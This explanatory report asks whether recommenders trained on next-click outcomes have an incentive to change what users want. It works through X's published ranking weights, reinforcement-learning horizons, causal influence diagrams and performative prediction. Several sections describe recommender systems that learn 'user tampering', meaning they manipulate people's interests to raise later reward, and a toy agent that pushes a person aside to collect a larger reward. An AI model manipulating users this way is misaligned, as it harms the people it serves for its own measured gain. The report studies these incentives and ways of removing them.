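# Do short-horizon recommenders have an incentive to change what users want?

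## How recommenders are trained, and the claim that they change what users want

A recommender is software that chooses which items to show a person, such as posts in a social feed, videos on a streaming site, or products in an online shop. Large platforms carry far more items than anyone could look through, so recommenders determine much of what their users see. Since at least 2019, critics have argued that recommenders also change what people want, because a platform can more easily please, and earn more from, users whose wants have changed. The main reply is that engineers train most recommenders to predict the next click or view, and this training doesn't reward changing a user in a way that benefits the platform weeks later. How well this reply applies to a given system depends on what data the system learns from and how far into the future the outcomes it is trained on extend.

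### How a feed picks the next post

X (formerly Twitter) is a convenient example because it has published code for its default "For You" feed. It released code in March 2023 and January 2026, then a much fuller version on 13 August 2026 that added the working weights and the code X uses to train its prediction model. Antipov (2026) goes through the August release in detail in the Russian-language article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

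The system builds a new feed for each request, first collecting posts it might show. One component, Thunder, fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. Two others, Phoenix and SimClusters, search the rest of the site, where Phoenix narrows millions of posts to a small set. Filters remove duplicates, posts older than 48 hours, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked. Then a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots, estimates the probability of each of many reactions the user might have to each remaining post, such as liking it, replying, reposting it, following its author, copying its link, lingering over it, muting the author or reporting it.

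The system turns these estimates into one number per post:

$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n$$

Here $p_1$ is the predicted probability of one reaction, such as a like, and $w_1$ is the fixed weight X gives it. In the August release, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. Pressing "not interested" had a weight of −43.2, muting the author −58.8 and reporting the post −234. For a follow, Antipov gives 4 and Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* (2026) gives 8. The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will react, not the number of reactions already received. Some readers had concluded that one report would cancel 468 likes, and a day later X added a note to correct them. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a very large weight to have a noticeable effect.

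Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the model gives one post a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and another a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. Both have a 1 in 20,000 chance of a report. The first post scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.012, or about 0.088. The second scores 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.012, or about 0.158, so it ranks higher even though the user is less likely to like it. X then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, marks down repeated posts by one author, and reorders the posts so that neighbouring ones are less alike.

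*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of this pipeline, treats the probabilities as forecasts and the weights as the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. X changes the weights often. It cut the weight on replies from 13.5 in the 2023 code to 5 in the August 2026 code. In October 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, announced two further changes, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (2026) described as a move away from relying primarily on likes, reposts and replies. X still seems to use a weighted sum. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading by the X user Mick of the code from about the start of December 2026, put the weight on a like at 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" at −55.72. The public code is incomplete. Kumari (2026), in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reported that X keeps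 private the systems that use its Grok AI models to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

All the reactions that Antipov lists are to the post on the screen, and none measures whether the user comes back tomorrow or what they will enjoy next month. Following an author comes closest to a lasting effect, since followed accounts supply future candidates, but the model still predicts only whether the user will press the button now. A recommender like this, which scores each candidate by the predicted immediate response to it and shows the highest-scoring one, is a next-item ranker. The responses, such as clicks, likes, watch time and return visits, are collectively called engagement.

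X trains the production version of Phoenix continuously on live data. Users react to what the feed shows them, X logs their reactions, and the model learns from the log before it ranks the next batch of posts. Any effect the feed has on its users therefore shows up in the data used to train later versions. This loop is why people worry that even such a simple system could change what users want.

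### Supervised learning, bandits and reinforcement learning

Next-item rankers mostly rely on supervised learning, which fits a model to predict recorded outcomes from recorded inputs. Google's *Softmax training*, a page from a course for engineers, describes one common type, in which the inputs are features of the user and the outcomes are the items that user interacted with. A loss function measures the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the recorded outcomes, and training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce it.

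Written out, the log $D_t$ at time $t$ is a list of entries, each with a user's situation, an item that the system showed and the response that followed. Training picks the parameters

$$\theta_t = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta; D_t)$$

that give the smallest total error $L$ on that log. The log is complete before training on it starts. No choice of parameters can alter an entry in it, so no choice can reduce the error by making people easier to predict. The *next* log, $D_{t+1}$, does depend on $\theta_t$, because the model with those parameters chose what people saw. But $D_{t+1}$ plays no part in the selection of $\theta_t$. A model that happened to make its users more predictable would leave an easier log to its successor and get no credit for it.

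Contextual bandits come closer to the recommender's real situation. A bandit algorithm sees a context (the user and the moment), picks an item, and observes the response to that item alone. It therefore has to show some items whose appeal is uncertain in order to learn about them, which is called exploration. The standard version of the problem assumes that the algorithm's choices don't affect which contexts come later, and the goal is to get the best immediate response in each round.

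Reinforcement learning (RL) drops that assumption. It describes a situation as a *state*; each action brings a reward and also helps to determine the state that comes next. The learner searches for a policy, a rule for picking actions given the state, that makes the following sum as large as possible on average:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The $r$'s are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the weight of each later step's reward relative to the step before. With $\gamma = 0$, only the current reward counts, and the learner has the same objective as a bandit. A click ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 of a click now with $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 0.90 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The weights on all steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Engineers often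 use this sum as a rough measure of the learner's horizon, in steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the horizon barely extends past one session of scrolling if each step is a post, but it extends past a week if each step is a day.

The property of these methods that matters most for whether they change users is the horizon, which is how far into the future the outcomes used to train or select a system extend. A system has a short horizon, or is *myopic*, if engineers train it only on the outcome of the current recommendation. Supervised next-item rankers and ordinary bandits are myopic. An RL system with $\gamma$ above 0 is not, and if its state carries information about the user's tastes, its training can in principle favour actions that change those tastes to increase later reward. The horizon can vary within each type of method, since engineers can fit a supervised model to an outcome measured a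 week later or run RL with $\gamma = 0$.

### Russell's claim

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a strong form of the claim in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on how to keep advanced AI under human control. He argues that an algorithm designed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items it shows, does best by changing what people want rather than by showing them what they already like to click on: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." A platform can then show these users items they are likely to click on, and so earn more. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, so pushing users towards the extremes would help the algorithm maximise clicks. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

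He explains this by saying that the algorithm, like any rational entity, learns to modify the state of its environment, in this case the user's mind, to maximise its own reward. State, environment and reward are terms from reinforcement learning, and the description fits an RL system with a long horizon well. It fits a next-item ranker badly because the ranker's objective includes no later states, so it doesn't reward the ranker for changing them.

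A click-maximising system gains from users who reliably click on something the platform can supply, and predictability matters only as a means to that. Someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but of no use to the platform. Russell's remark about extreme political views implies this narrower condition, since he is describing people who reliably click on a certain kind of post.

### The objection

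Zach Freitas-Groff (zdgroff) asked for evidence in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021). He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system could and would do what Russell described, but doubted that existing ones were doing it. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so noise would swamp any gain from it, as would the much larger gain from showing people things they were already likely to click on. In a reply below the post, he added that changing someone takes prolonged exposure, which means many recommended videos, and the clicks on all those videos should count for far more than any effect on the person's later behaviour.

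Freitas-Groff offered this as a guess about magnitudes, and neither he nor anyone who replied had a measurement. It also compares the wrong quantities, or at least not quite the right ones. A system choosing between two videos gets clicks from either, so picking the one that changes the user loses only the difference in immediate clicks, which can be small. If the change lasts, it brings further gains at every later visit. The swamping argument is therefore weaker than it looks for a system with a long horizon. It is unnecessary for a next-item ranker, because later gains do not enter the ranking, whatever their size.

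Freitas-Groff also distinguished preferences from information. Introducing someone to an unfamiliar YouTube channel makes them more likely to click on its next videos, and a system could benefit from that, but he would not call it a change in what the person wants. Another participant, Ozzie Gooen, thought the line between the two was thin. The distinction doesn't affect the ranker's results, since clicks go up either way. In the broader sense, which is the one experimenters can measure, a preference shift is a change in how a user would respond to the same items, caused at least partly by what the system showed. Discovering a channel counts as a shift under that definition, so a finding of preference shift need not mean anything as deep as a change of political conviction.

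A commenter with the handle reallyeli offered a simpler explanation than Russell's. People click on extreme political content, so a click-maximising algorithm shows it to them, and they grow more radical as a result, in a self-reinforcing cycle. The algorithm would then radicalise people without benefiting from their being radical. Another commenter, SamClarke, replied that it hardly matters whether a model "intends" anything, because if changing users is a good way to reduce the loss, training will select a model that does it. reallyeli answered with a test that doesn't depend on intention, asking whether training would select a model that showed less extreme content if that content did not make people's views more predictable. reallyeli guessed that it would select the same model, since extreme content also gets clicks in the short term, but acknowledged that the guess might be wrong.

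For a supervised ranker fitted to a given log, the guess is right by construction. The fitting procedure uses only recorded responses, so the same log yields the same model whether or not people's views harden afterwards. Over many rounds of retraining, the logs would differ depending on whether views had hardened, because people would click differently, but that difference would not show that training had rewarded the hardening. For an RL system with a long horizon, the guess could fail. The commenter nora thought that Russell's conclusion follows if people's preferences are malleable and recommenders are strong enough to detect it. Those two conditions leave out the horizon, since training must also credit the system with what happens later. Flodorner, in the same discussion, came closest to this point by noting that Facebook had at least experimented with RL for its notifications.

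### Two genres

The following small example, invented for this report along with its numbers, shows exactly how the horizon matters. A system shows a user one item per step, from genre A or genre B. The probability that the user clicks on A is always 0.5. Genre B is an acquired taste, so the probability of a click on B starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.2 each time B is shown, until it reaches 0.9.

| Showing | Click probability, A | Click probability, B | Expected clicks so far, A only | Expected clicks so far, B only |
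|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 7.8 |

A short-horizon system compares 0.5 for A with 0.3 for B and shows A. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it shows A again, and it does the same at every later step. Over ten steps this brings 5.0 expected clicks, while showing B throughout would have brought 7.8. The two totals are equal after three steps, and B's is higher from the fourth step on.

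With an endless sequence of steps the answer depends on the discount factor. Compared with A, genre B loses 0.2 at the first step, is level at the second, gains 0.2 at the third and gains 0.4 at every step after that. Showing B throughout is better when

$$-0.2 + 0.2\gamma^2 + \frac{0.4\gamma^3}{1-\gamma} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 > 1$, and that holds once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.54. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the discounted total is 1.00 for A and 0.95 for B; at $\gamma = 0.6$ it is 1.25 for A and about 1.34 for B. A discount factor of 0.54 is low. It gives the whole of the future only about 1.2 times the weight of the present step, so a system need not look far ahead for B to pay.

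That result depends on how quickly this user changes. If each showing of B raised its appeal by 0.02 instead of 0.2, the two genres would become equally appealing only after 21 steps, and the threshold for $\gamma$ would rise to about 0.915. Freitas-Groff's doubt carries weight here, because the harder people are to change, the longer a system's horizon must be before changing them is worthwhile. A slower change would also be harder to detect, since a learner would have to show B many times, losing clicks, before the improvement stood out from ordinary variation. The short-horizon system shows A at either speed.

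The example also illustrates Russell's result on a small scale. A user who clicks on A half the time is as unpredictable as a coin toss, while the user who has acquired a taste for B clicks nine times in ten and is easier to predict. The example matches an experiment that reallyeli proposed in the forum discussion, in which an algorithm chooses between an item with a high chance of a click and one with a lower chance that leaves the people who click on it more polarised. If the algorithm consistently picks the second item, it is giving up clicks now, and later clicks are a plausible reason.

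The difference between the two systems depends heavily on B starting at 0.3. If B started at 0.6, the short-horizon system would show it from the first step, because 0.6 is more than 0.5, and the user's interest in B would climb to 0.9. A long-horizon system would do the same, so someone who saw only the two feeds could not tell the systems apart. Even when B starts at 0.3, exploration may happen to show it to the user twice. Its click probability then reaches 0.7, and the short-horizon system prefers B from then on without any planning.

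### Three questions

Arguments about recommenders and taste often run together three questions that can have different answers for the same system:

1. Does the system change its users, so that they respond to the same items differently from before?
2. Would it gain by doing so? An incentive for a behaviour exists when the behaviour would raise the system's measured performance.
3. Can its training act on that gain?

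When B starts at 0.6, the short-horizon system changes the user and gets more clicks as a result, but those extra clicks do not influence its choice. When B starts at 0.3, the system shows only A and leaves the user unchanged, even though changing the user would gain it an expected 2.8 more clicks over ten steps. That possible gain does not influence its choice either. An incentive that exists but that training cannot act on is called a *hidden* incentive, and one that training can act on is called *revealed*.

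Field studies tend to test only whether a system changes its users. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned some users of X to its algorithmic feed. According to the summary by Nature Asia, these users became more active on the site, their policy priorities moved to the right, and they more often followed conservative activists. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had little effect on their views or on whom they followed, so the changes seem to persist after the algorithmic feed is turned off. This is good evidence that a live feed can change its users. It does not show that the political shift caused the extra activity, because a feed that predicts reactions well would increase activity even among people whose politics did not change. A ranker that scored posts purely by immediate reactions could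 also have produced the same result, if conservative and activist posts already drew more of those reactions.

Russell's account holds only if the answer to all three questions is yes. Freitas-Groff's doubts are about the second question, whether the gain from changing people is large enough to matter compared with the gain from showing them what they already like. The short-horizon objection is about the third, and it can succeed even if the gain is large. It depends on how a system is trained, so it holds for a ranker fitted to immediate clicks but may fail for another system on the same platform that is trained on what the same users do the following week.

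## Causal diagrams that show when a recommender gains by changing its user

The two-genre example had a definite answer because it fixed every click probability. Nobody has those numbers for a real feed, but knowing which quantities influence which others is often enough to rule out an incentive. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this with causal influence diagrams. People traditionally use influence diagrams to make better decisions, but the paper uses them to predict how a system trained to maximise something will behave.

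### Nodes, arrows and incentives

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. A decision node stands for a choice the system makes, such as which posts to show. A utility node stands for a quantity that training maximises, such as clicks. Chance nodes stand for everything else that matters, such as the user's opinions. An arrow means that one node directly affects another, except that an arrow into a decision node marks information the system has when it chooses. The arrows cannot form a loop, so anything that changes over time needs a separate node for each moment.

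In the team's recommender example, the system chooses a series of posts to maximise clicks. One arrow runs from the posts to the clicks. Another runs from the posts to the user's opinions after reading them, and a third runs from those opinions to the clicks.

A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if its influence over $X$ makes a difference to its utility. To test for one, take the system's best decision and work out the expected utility $U$. Then suppose that $X$ alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while everything else stays as it was. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, the expected utility changes:

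$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

If the system chooses all ten items for the two-genre user in one decision, its best choice is B every time, which brings 7.8 expected clicks. If the user's taste were instead what it would have been after ten showings of A, the same ten showings of B would bring only 3.0. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's taste.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision permits such an incentive on $X$ if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. When such a path exists, whether there is an incentive depends on the numbers. In the recommender example, a path leads from posts through influenced opinions to clicks. No path runs through the user's *original* opinions, because the posts come too late to affect them. The system would gain if it could choose those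 opinions, but it can't. An earlier definition counted variables like these, which the decision can't affect, and so overstated the incentives, according to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020).

### The path through a user's interests

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew a diagram for a recommender that makes one decision after another. Each step $x$ has four nodes:

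| Node | What it stands for | What directly affects it |
|---|---|---|
| $A_x$ | The recommendation | $S_x$, as information |
| $S_x$ | The recorded state, mainly how the user responded to recent recommendations | $S_{x-1}$, $A_{x-1}$, $I_{x-1}$ |
| $I_x$ | The user's interests, which the system does not observe | $A_{x-1}$, $I_{x-1}$ |
| $R_x$ | The reward, which depends on how the record changed | $S_x$, $S_{x+1}$ |

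They justify the separate node for interests with a story about two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for the two, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next, so the records alone cannot account for the difference.

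The path that the designers intend is $A_x \to S_{x+1} \to R_x$. The system recommends something, the record shows a click, and the click brings a reward. The diagram also contains the path

$$A_x \to I_{x+1} \to S_{x+2} \to R_{x+1}.$$

Here the recommendation changes the user's interests, the changed interests affect the response to the next recommendation, and that response brings a reward one step later. Longer paths pass through the user's interests at several steps before reaching a reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call a system's use of these paths *user tampering*, and they trained a simulated recommender that learned to do it.

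With a discount factor of 0, $R_x$ is the only utility node left, and it depends on $S_x$ and $S_{x+1}$. $S_x$ and the user's present interests $I_x$ are already settled when the system chooses the recommendation $A_x$. $S_{x+1}$ depends on all three, so the recommendation can affect $R_x$ only through $S_{x+1}$. The recommendation also affects the next step's interests, $I_{x+1}$, but the arrows from there lead only to later records and later rewards. No path runs from the recommendation through the user's interests to the utility, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on those interests.

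If the utility node were the platform's total engagement over a year, the diagram would contain the path again, because the clicks that changed interests bring later would count toward that total. A feed may therefore have a hidden incentive if the path appears in the platform's diagram but not in the diagram of the feed's training.

### What counts as one step

This argument seems to conflict with the example in *Agent Incentives*, where the recommender makes only one decision but the diagram still has a path through the user's opinions. The path exists because that decision selects a whole series of posts and the recommender's utility is the clicks on all of them, so reading the early posts can change how the user responds to the later ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans also allow a recommendation to be a bundle of articles, but in their diagram a recommendation affects interests only from the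 next step on. That assumption is less reasonable for a bundle of thirty posts than for a single post.

Inspecting the diagram won't reveal the problem, because a single arrow can always replace a chain of arrows through an intermediate node and give the same predictions. A commenter pointed this out under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a post about the recommender example. The arrow from $A_x$ to $S_{x+1}$ may therefore hide a change in the user's interests between the first article in a bundle and the last.

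The same commenter, who wrote the related paper *Counterfactual Planning*, gave an example in which a system picks a sequence of five posts and the user either clicks through to the next one or leaves. The user clicks on a post about cats with probability 0.5. They click on a first post about pandas with probability 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post. Five cat posts therefore bring about 0.97 expected clicks (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125), while five panda posts bring 2.0 (5 × 0.4).

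A learner with a discount factor of 0 that picks whole sequences and is rewarded for total clicks can learn to show pandas. It has an incentive to change the user, and training can teach it to act on that incentive. A next-item ranker serving the same user compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows cats every time. X's published scoring is like the next-item ranker, since it predicts reactions to one post at a time. A system that chooses a page of videos to maximise watch time for the session is like the sequence learner. Even a single item can be long enough to create this incentive, because a viewer may become interested in a subject halfway through a two-hour video and keep watching.

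The loophole only covers changes that take hold and raise the reward within a single step. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that, during training, a system cannot carry out influence that takes $N$ steps if its horizon is shorter than $N$. A bandit that picks sessions could learn to get someone hooked on pandas for an evening, but it would get no credit for a change in their politics that took months to increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues also warn that it is often not obvious whether a system is myopic.

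According to Everitt and colleagues, the decision node in a single-decision diagram can also represent the choice of an entire policy rather than one list of posts. A company that picks between two rankers by comparing a month of engagement makes one decision whose utility covers the month. The diagram of the company's choice then includes the path through users' interests, even if the diagram of each ranker's training does not.

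### Why a path is not enough

A path through the user's interests shows that an incentive is possible, but the system must also be able to raise its reward by using the path. In the two-genre example, the path exists for any discount factor above 0, but at 0.5 the system still does better by showing A. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later exposure at +100. Converting him raises the total reward only if the system counts more than two steps. The two-step and three-step diagrams are the same in every way that matters to the criterion, so we have to compare the rewards to distinguish the cases. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives and that it requires the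 analyst to know the causal relationships beforehand.

Carroll and colleagues nevertheless describe a system with a one-step horizon that has an incentive to influence its users. It shows clickbait, which gets clicks now but makes people distrust its recommendations later. This is consistent with the analysis above because their definition is broader. They count an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy leaves the person different from how they would have been if the system had done nothing. The loss of trust meets that definition, but it doesn't help the system get the click, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on trust.

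### Scoring against the user's original interests

Everitt and colleagues proposed a way to remove the path from a system that has one. Engineers train a separate model of the user's original opinions and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, rather than for actual clicks. The diagram then has no arrow from influenced opinions to the utility node. The system still has an incentive to show things the user would like, because those raise the predicted clicks. In the panda example, original interests give every panda post a click probability of 0.4, so five of them score about 0.66 and the recommender chooses the cat posts, which score 0.97. The platform gives up about half of the clicks it could have got.

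The model has to predict what the user would have clicked on before seeing any of the other posts. Ordinary logs are unsuitable because they include clicks on panda posts by people who came to like pandas through earlier panda posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the platform showed it alone. The commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post replied that learning from one post per user would work but would leave much less usable data, which could make the recommendations much worse.

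Armstrong and Gorman themselves raised a subtler problem. In their example, a mobile game matches new players with stronger opponents who carry expensive weapons, to make the losers want to buy them. Suppose the designers score purchases against the player's original ranking of the weapons. Losing to an opponent with a mace raises the mace in the player's ranking, but it also teaches the player how to use one, and the two changes always occur together in the data. A model in which purchases depend on the ranking fits the data, but so does one in which they depend on the knowledge. If training produces the second model, resetting the ranking has no effect, and the system keeps promoting maces. The same could happen in a feed if designers froze a user's preferences but not their familiarity with particular channels, which is the distinction Freitas-Groff drew between preferences and information.

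In reply, Everitt's team agreed that removing the incentive doesn't protect a variable from side effects, and said they had added the word "instrumental" to the name to make that clearer. Armstrong thought the danger went beyond side effects, because a system could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the model becomes outdated. If someone becomes interested in politics of their own accord, a system that relies on the old model will keep showing them little about politics, however often they click on it. Updating the model solves this, but the update also includes any changes the recommender has caused. A recommender with a long horizon can then gain by changing the user again, because those changes feed into the next version of the model. Designers would need to separate the changes that would have happened anyway from those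 the system caused. Kasirzadeh and Evans credit Carroll's earlier work on penalising preference shifts with some progress on this.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that the objective can do harm even when the model is accurate. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the platform records his preferences, the policy that best satisfies those preferences keeps showing him conspiracy content, even if he later loses interest. Retraining the model periodically may not help, because by then Bob may ask for more. In another of their examples, Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition encourages him to become one and keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate it.

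### Ignoring effects that run through interests

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general repair, which lets the user's interests change but gives the system no credit for changing them. Let $a$ be a recommendation, $\bar{a}$ a default recommendation, and $Z_a$ and $Z_{\bar{a}}$ the interests that would follow from each. Ordinary training maximises the expected value of $U(a, Z_a)$. A path-specific objective replaces it with

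$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})\,\big].$$

The system gets credit for the direct effect of $a$, calculated using the interests the user would have had under the default. Designers can estimate those interests by simulating a default policy they trust, by using a rule for how interests usually develop, or by assuming that interests don't change. The last option is equivalent to scoring against a frozen model. With the other two, a user who takes up politics independently would also do so under the default, so the system can adapt to the new interest.

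Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot-like agent that wants to reach an ice cream. The long way round brings a reward of 1 and the short way 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes the person and collects 10. With a path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed, the agent takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, so it still responds to the change even though it had no incentive to cause it.

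The main drawback is that experiments generally can't measure the quantity the objective requires, apart from effects within a single time step. A platform can observe users who received a recommendation and users who didn't, but not users who received it and whose interests developed as if they hadn't. It therefore needs a simulator, or assumptions that it can't test. It also needs a correct causal diagram and some way to observe interests, and someone must decide which parts of a person the system may influence.

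The default is difficult to choose as well. For a feed it might be a chronological list or a random selection, and each would shape people's interests differently. Carroll and colleagues later compared eight objectives for systems whose users change, including a similar one that evaluates outcomes using the preferences people would have had without the system. This objective doesn't favor keeping the user's preferences fixed, but it rules out helping people to improve on how they would have developed anyway, and a system optimizing it would still turn Derek into a poet. Under a stricter objective, which forbids any departure from that natural development, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of their examples.

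Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulation built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grow more interested in the topics they see, and those who get good recommendations visit more often. Twenty recommenders learn from clicks, and every ten steps copies of the best replace the worst. Farquhar's team changed the score used to rank the recommenders so that it no longer rewarded changes in interests but still rewarded user loyalty. Averaged over 100 runs, interests drifted more slowly than under the ordinary score, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time.

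The drift did not stop. Interests shifted somewhat even when recommendations were completely random, and faster when a recommender was accurate, because an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if users' interests are *stable*, which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to change for the worse when nothing in the system's objective favours changing them. In an example they give of unstable interests, the content that someone finds most interesting, given their present views, may also radicalise them.

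## How short-horizon systems shift users without an incentive to do so

A ranker can change its users' tastes even if nothing in its training rewards the change. In the two-genre example, two exploratory showings of B are enough to switch a short-horizon ranker to B. How long this takes depends on how often the ranker explores. Suppose it picks a genre at random on one step in ten, always has the user's exact current click probabilities, and stays with A when the two genres tie. It then shows B on one step in twenty, so the second showing comes at step 40 on average. After that, it shows B except when it randomly picks A. The user ends up with the same taste as under a long-horizon system, but takes longer to get there.

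The new taste is a by-product of exploration, but the process tends to keep changes that bring more clicks. If showing an item at random makes the user prefer it to the current favourite, the ranker switches to it and strengthens the new taste. If it puts the user off, the ranker goes back to the old favourite.

### What retraining leaves out

Drift doesn't require exploration either, since each new version of a ranker learns from people whom earlier versions have already affected. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, and they give recommendations as an example. They write $D(\theta)$ for the data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. The *performative risk* is the model's expected loss on the data it brings about:

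$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $z$ is one log entry and $\ell$ is the loss on it. The parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the data, so the slope of the performative risk has two terms:

$$\nabla \text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(z;\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(z)\big]$$

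where $q_\theta(z)$ is the probability of the entry under $D(\theta)$. Ordinary training computes only the term with $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$, because it treats the log as a fixed set of numbers. To compute the other term, engineers would have to know how people's behaviour varies with the model, and in general they don't.

If repeated retraining converges, it converges to a *performatively stable* model, meaning that refitting leaves it unchanged. This model may differ from the *performatively optimal* model, which has the lowest performative risk.

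An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A video site predicts how many hours a week each of a group of similar users will spend on a sports channel, and makes the same prediction $p$ for all of them. A higher prediction earns the channel a better place on the home page, so people watch more, and their viewing also becomes steadier. Hours watched have mean $1 + 0.5p$ and variance $1 - 0.2p$. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the gap between the mean and the prediction:

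$$\text{PR}(p) = (1 - 0.2p) + (1 - 0.5p)^2$$

| Prediction $p$ | Mean hours | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2.4 | 2.20 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

If the site starts by predicting 0 hours, its logs show a mean of 1 hour, so it refits the prediction to 1. Later refits give 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. At $p = 2$ people watch two hours on average, as predicted, so refitting no longer changes the prediction. The error is 0.60. A site that chose $p$ to minimize error after deployment would pick 2.4, for an error of 0.56. That prediction is 0.2 hours too high, but the error is still lower because the extra prominence makes viewing more predictable. Retraining would not keep the prediction at 2.4, because the logs would show a mean of 2.2. The next refit would lower the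 prediction to 2.2, and later ones would take it back towards 2.

The two terms of the slope explain this. With the data held fixed, the slope of the error is $p - 2$, which is zero at 2. Training leaves out the other term, $0.8 - 0.5p$, which is −0.2 at the same point, so the error would still fall if $p$ rose. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the two ways of reducing performative risk *learning* and *steering*. Moving from 2 to 2.4 worsens learning, raising the error on the existing data from 0.60 to 0.76, but steering then lowers the error by 0.20. Refitting never makes that trade, but an outer loop that compared the two predictions on separate groups of users could.

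In this example, most of the change in users happens without any incentive to cause it. Refitting raises mean viewing from 1 hour to 2, and steering would add only another 0.2. Refitting also lowers the variance from 1 to 0.6, and steering would lower it to 0.52. Users therefore become more predictable, as Stuart Russell predicted, even though the system has no incentive to make them so. But whether they become more or less predictable depends on the numbers chosen. If prominence made viewing *less* regular, with variance $1 + 0.2p$, refitting would still settle at a prediction of 2, while the optimal prediction would fall to 1.6.

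Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin that leans further towards whatever the model predicts. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time without the model's influence, and the strength of that influence in their formula is 0.2. Refitting raises the chance of heads to 75%, and the optimal model raises it to about 77%. They proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is suitably curved and small changes in the model don't make people's responses jump. Refitting is sure to settle only if people respond weakly enough. If mean viewing in the sports example rose by 1.1 hours for every extra hour predicted, the prediction would climb without limit.

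Accurate predictions do not reveal how much the system has changed people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data there never contradict the model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that, for losses such as squared error, predictors that pass a strong calibration test on the outcomes they cause are also stable. An engineer at the video site would see users watching two hours, as forecast. To discover that they used to watch one hour, the engineer would need a group of users who never saw the promoted channel.

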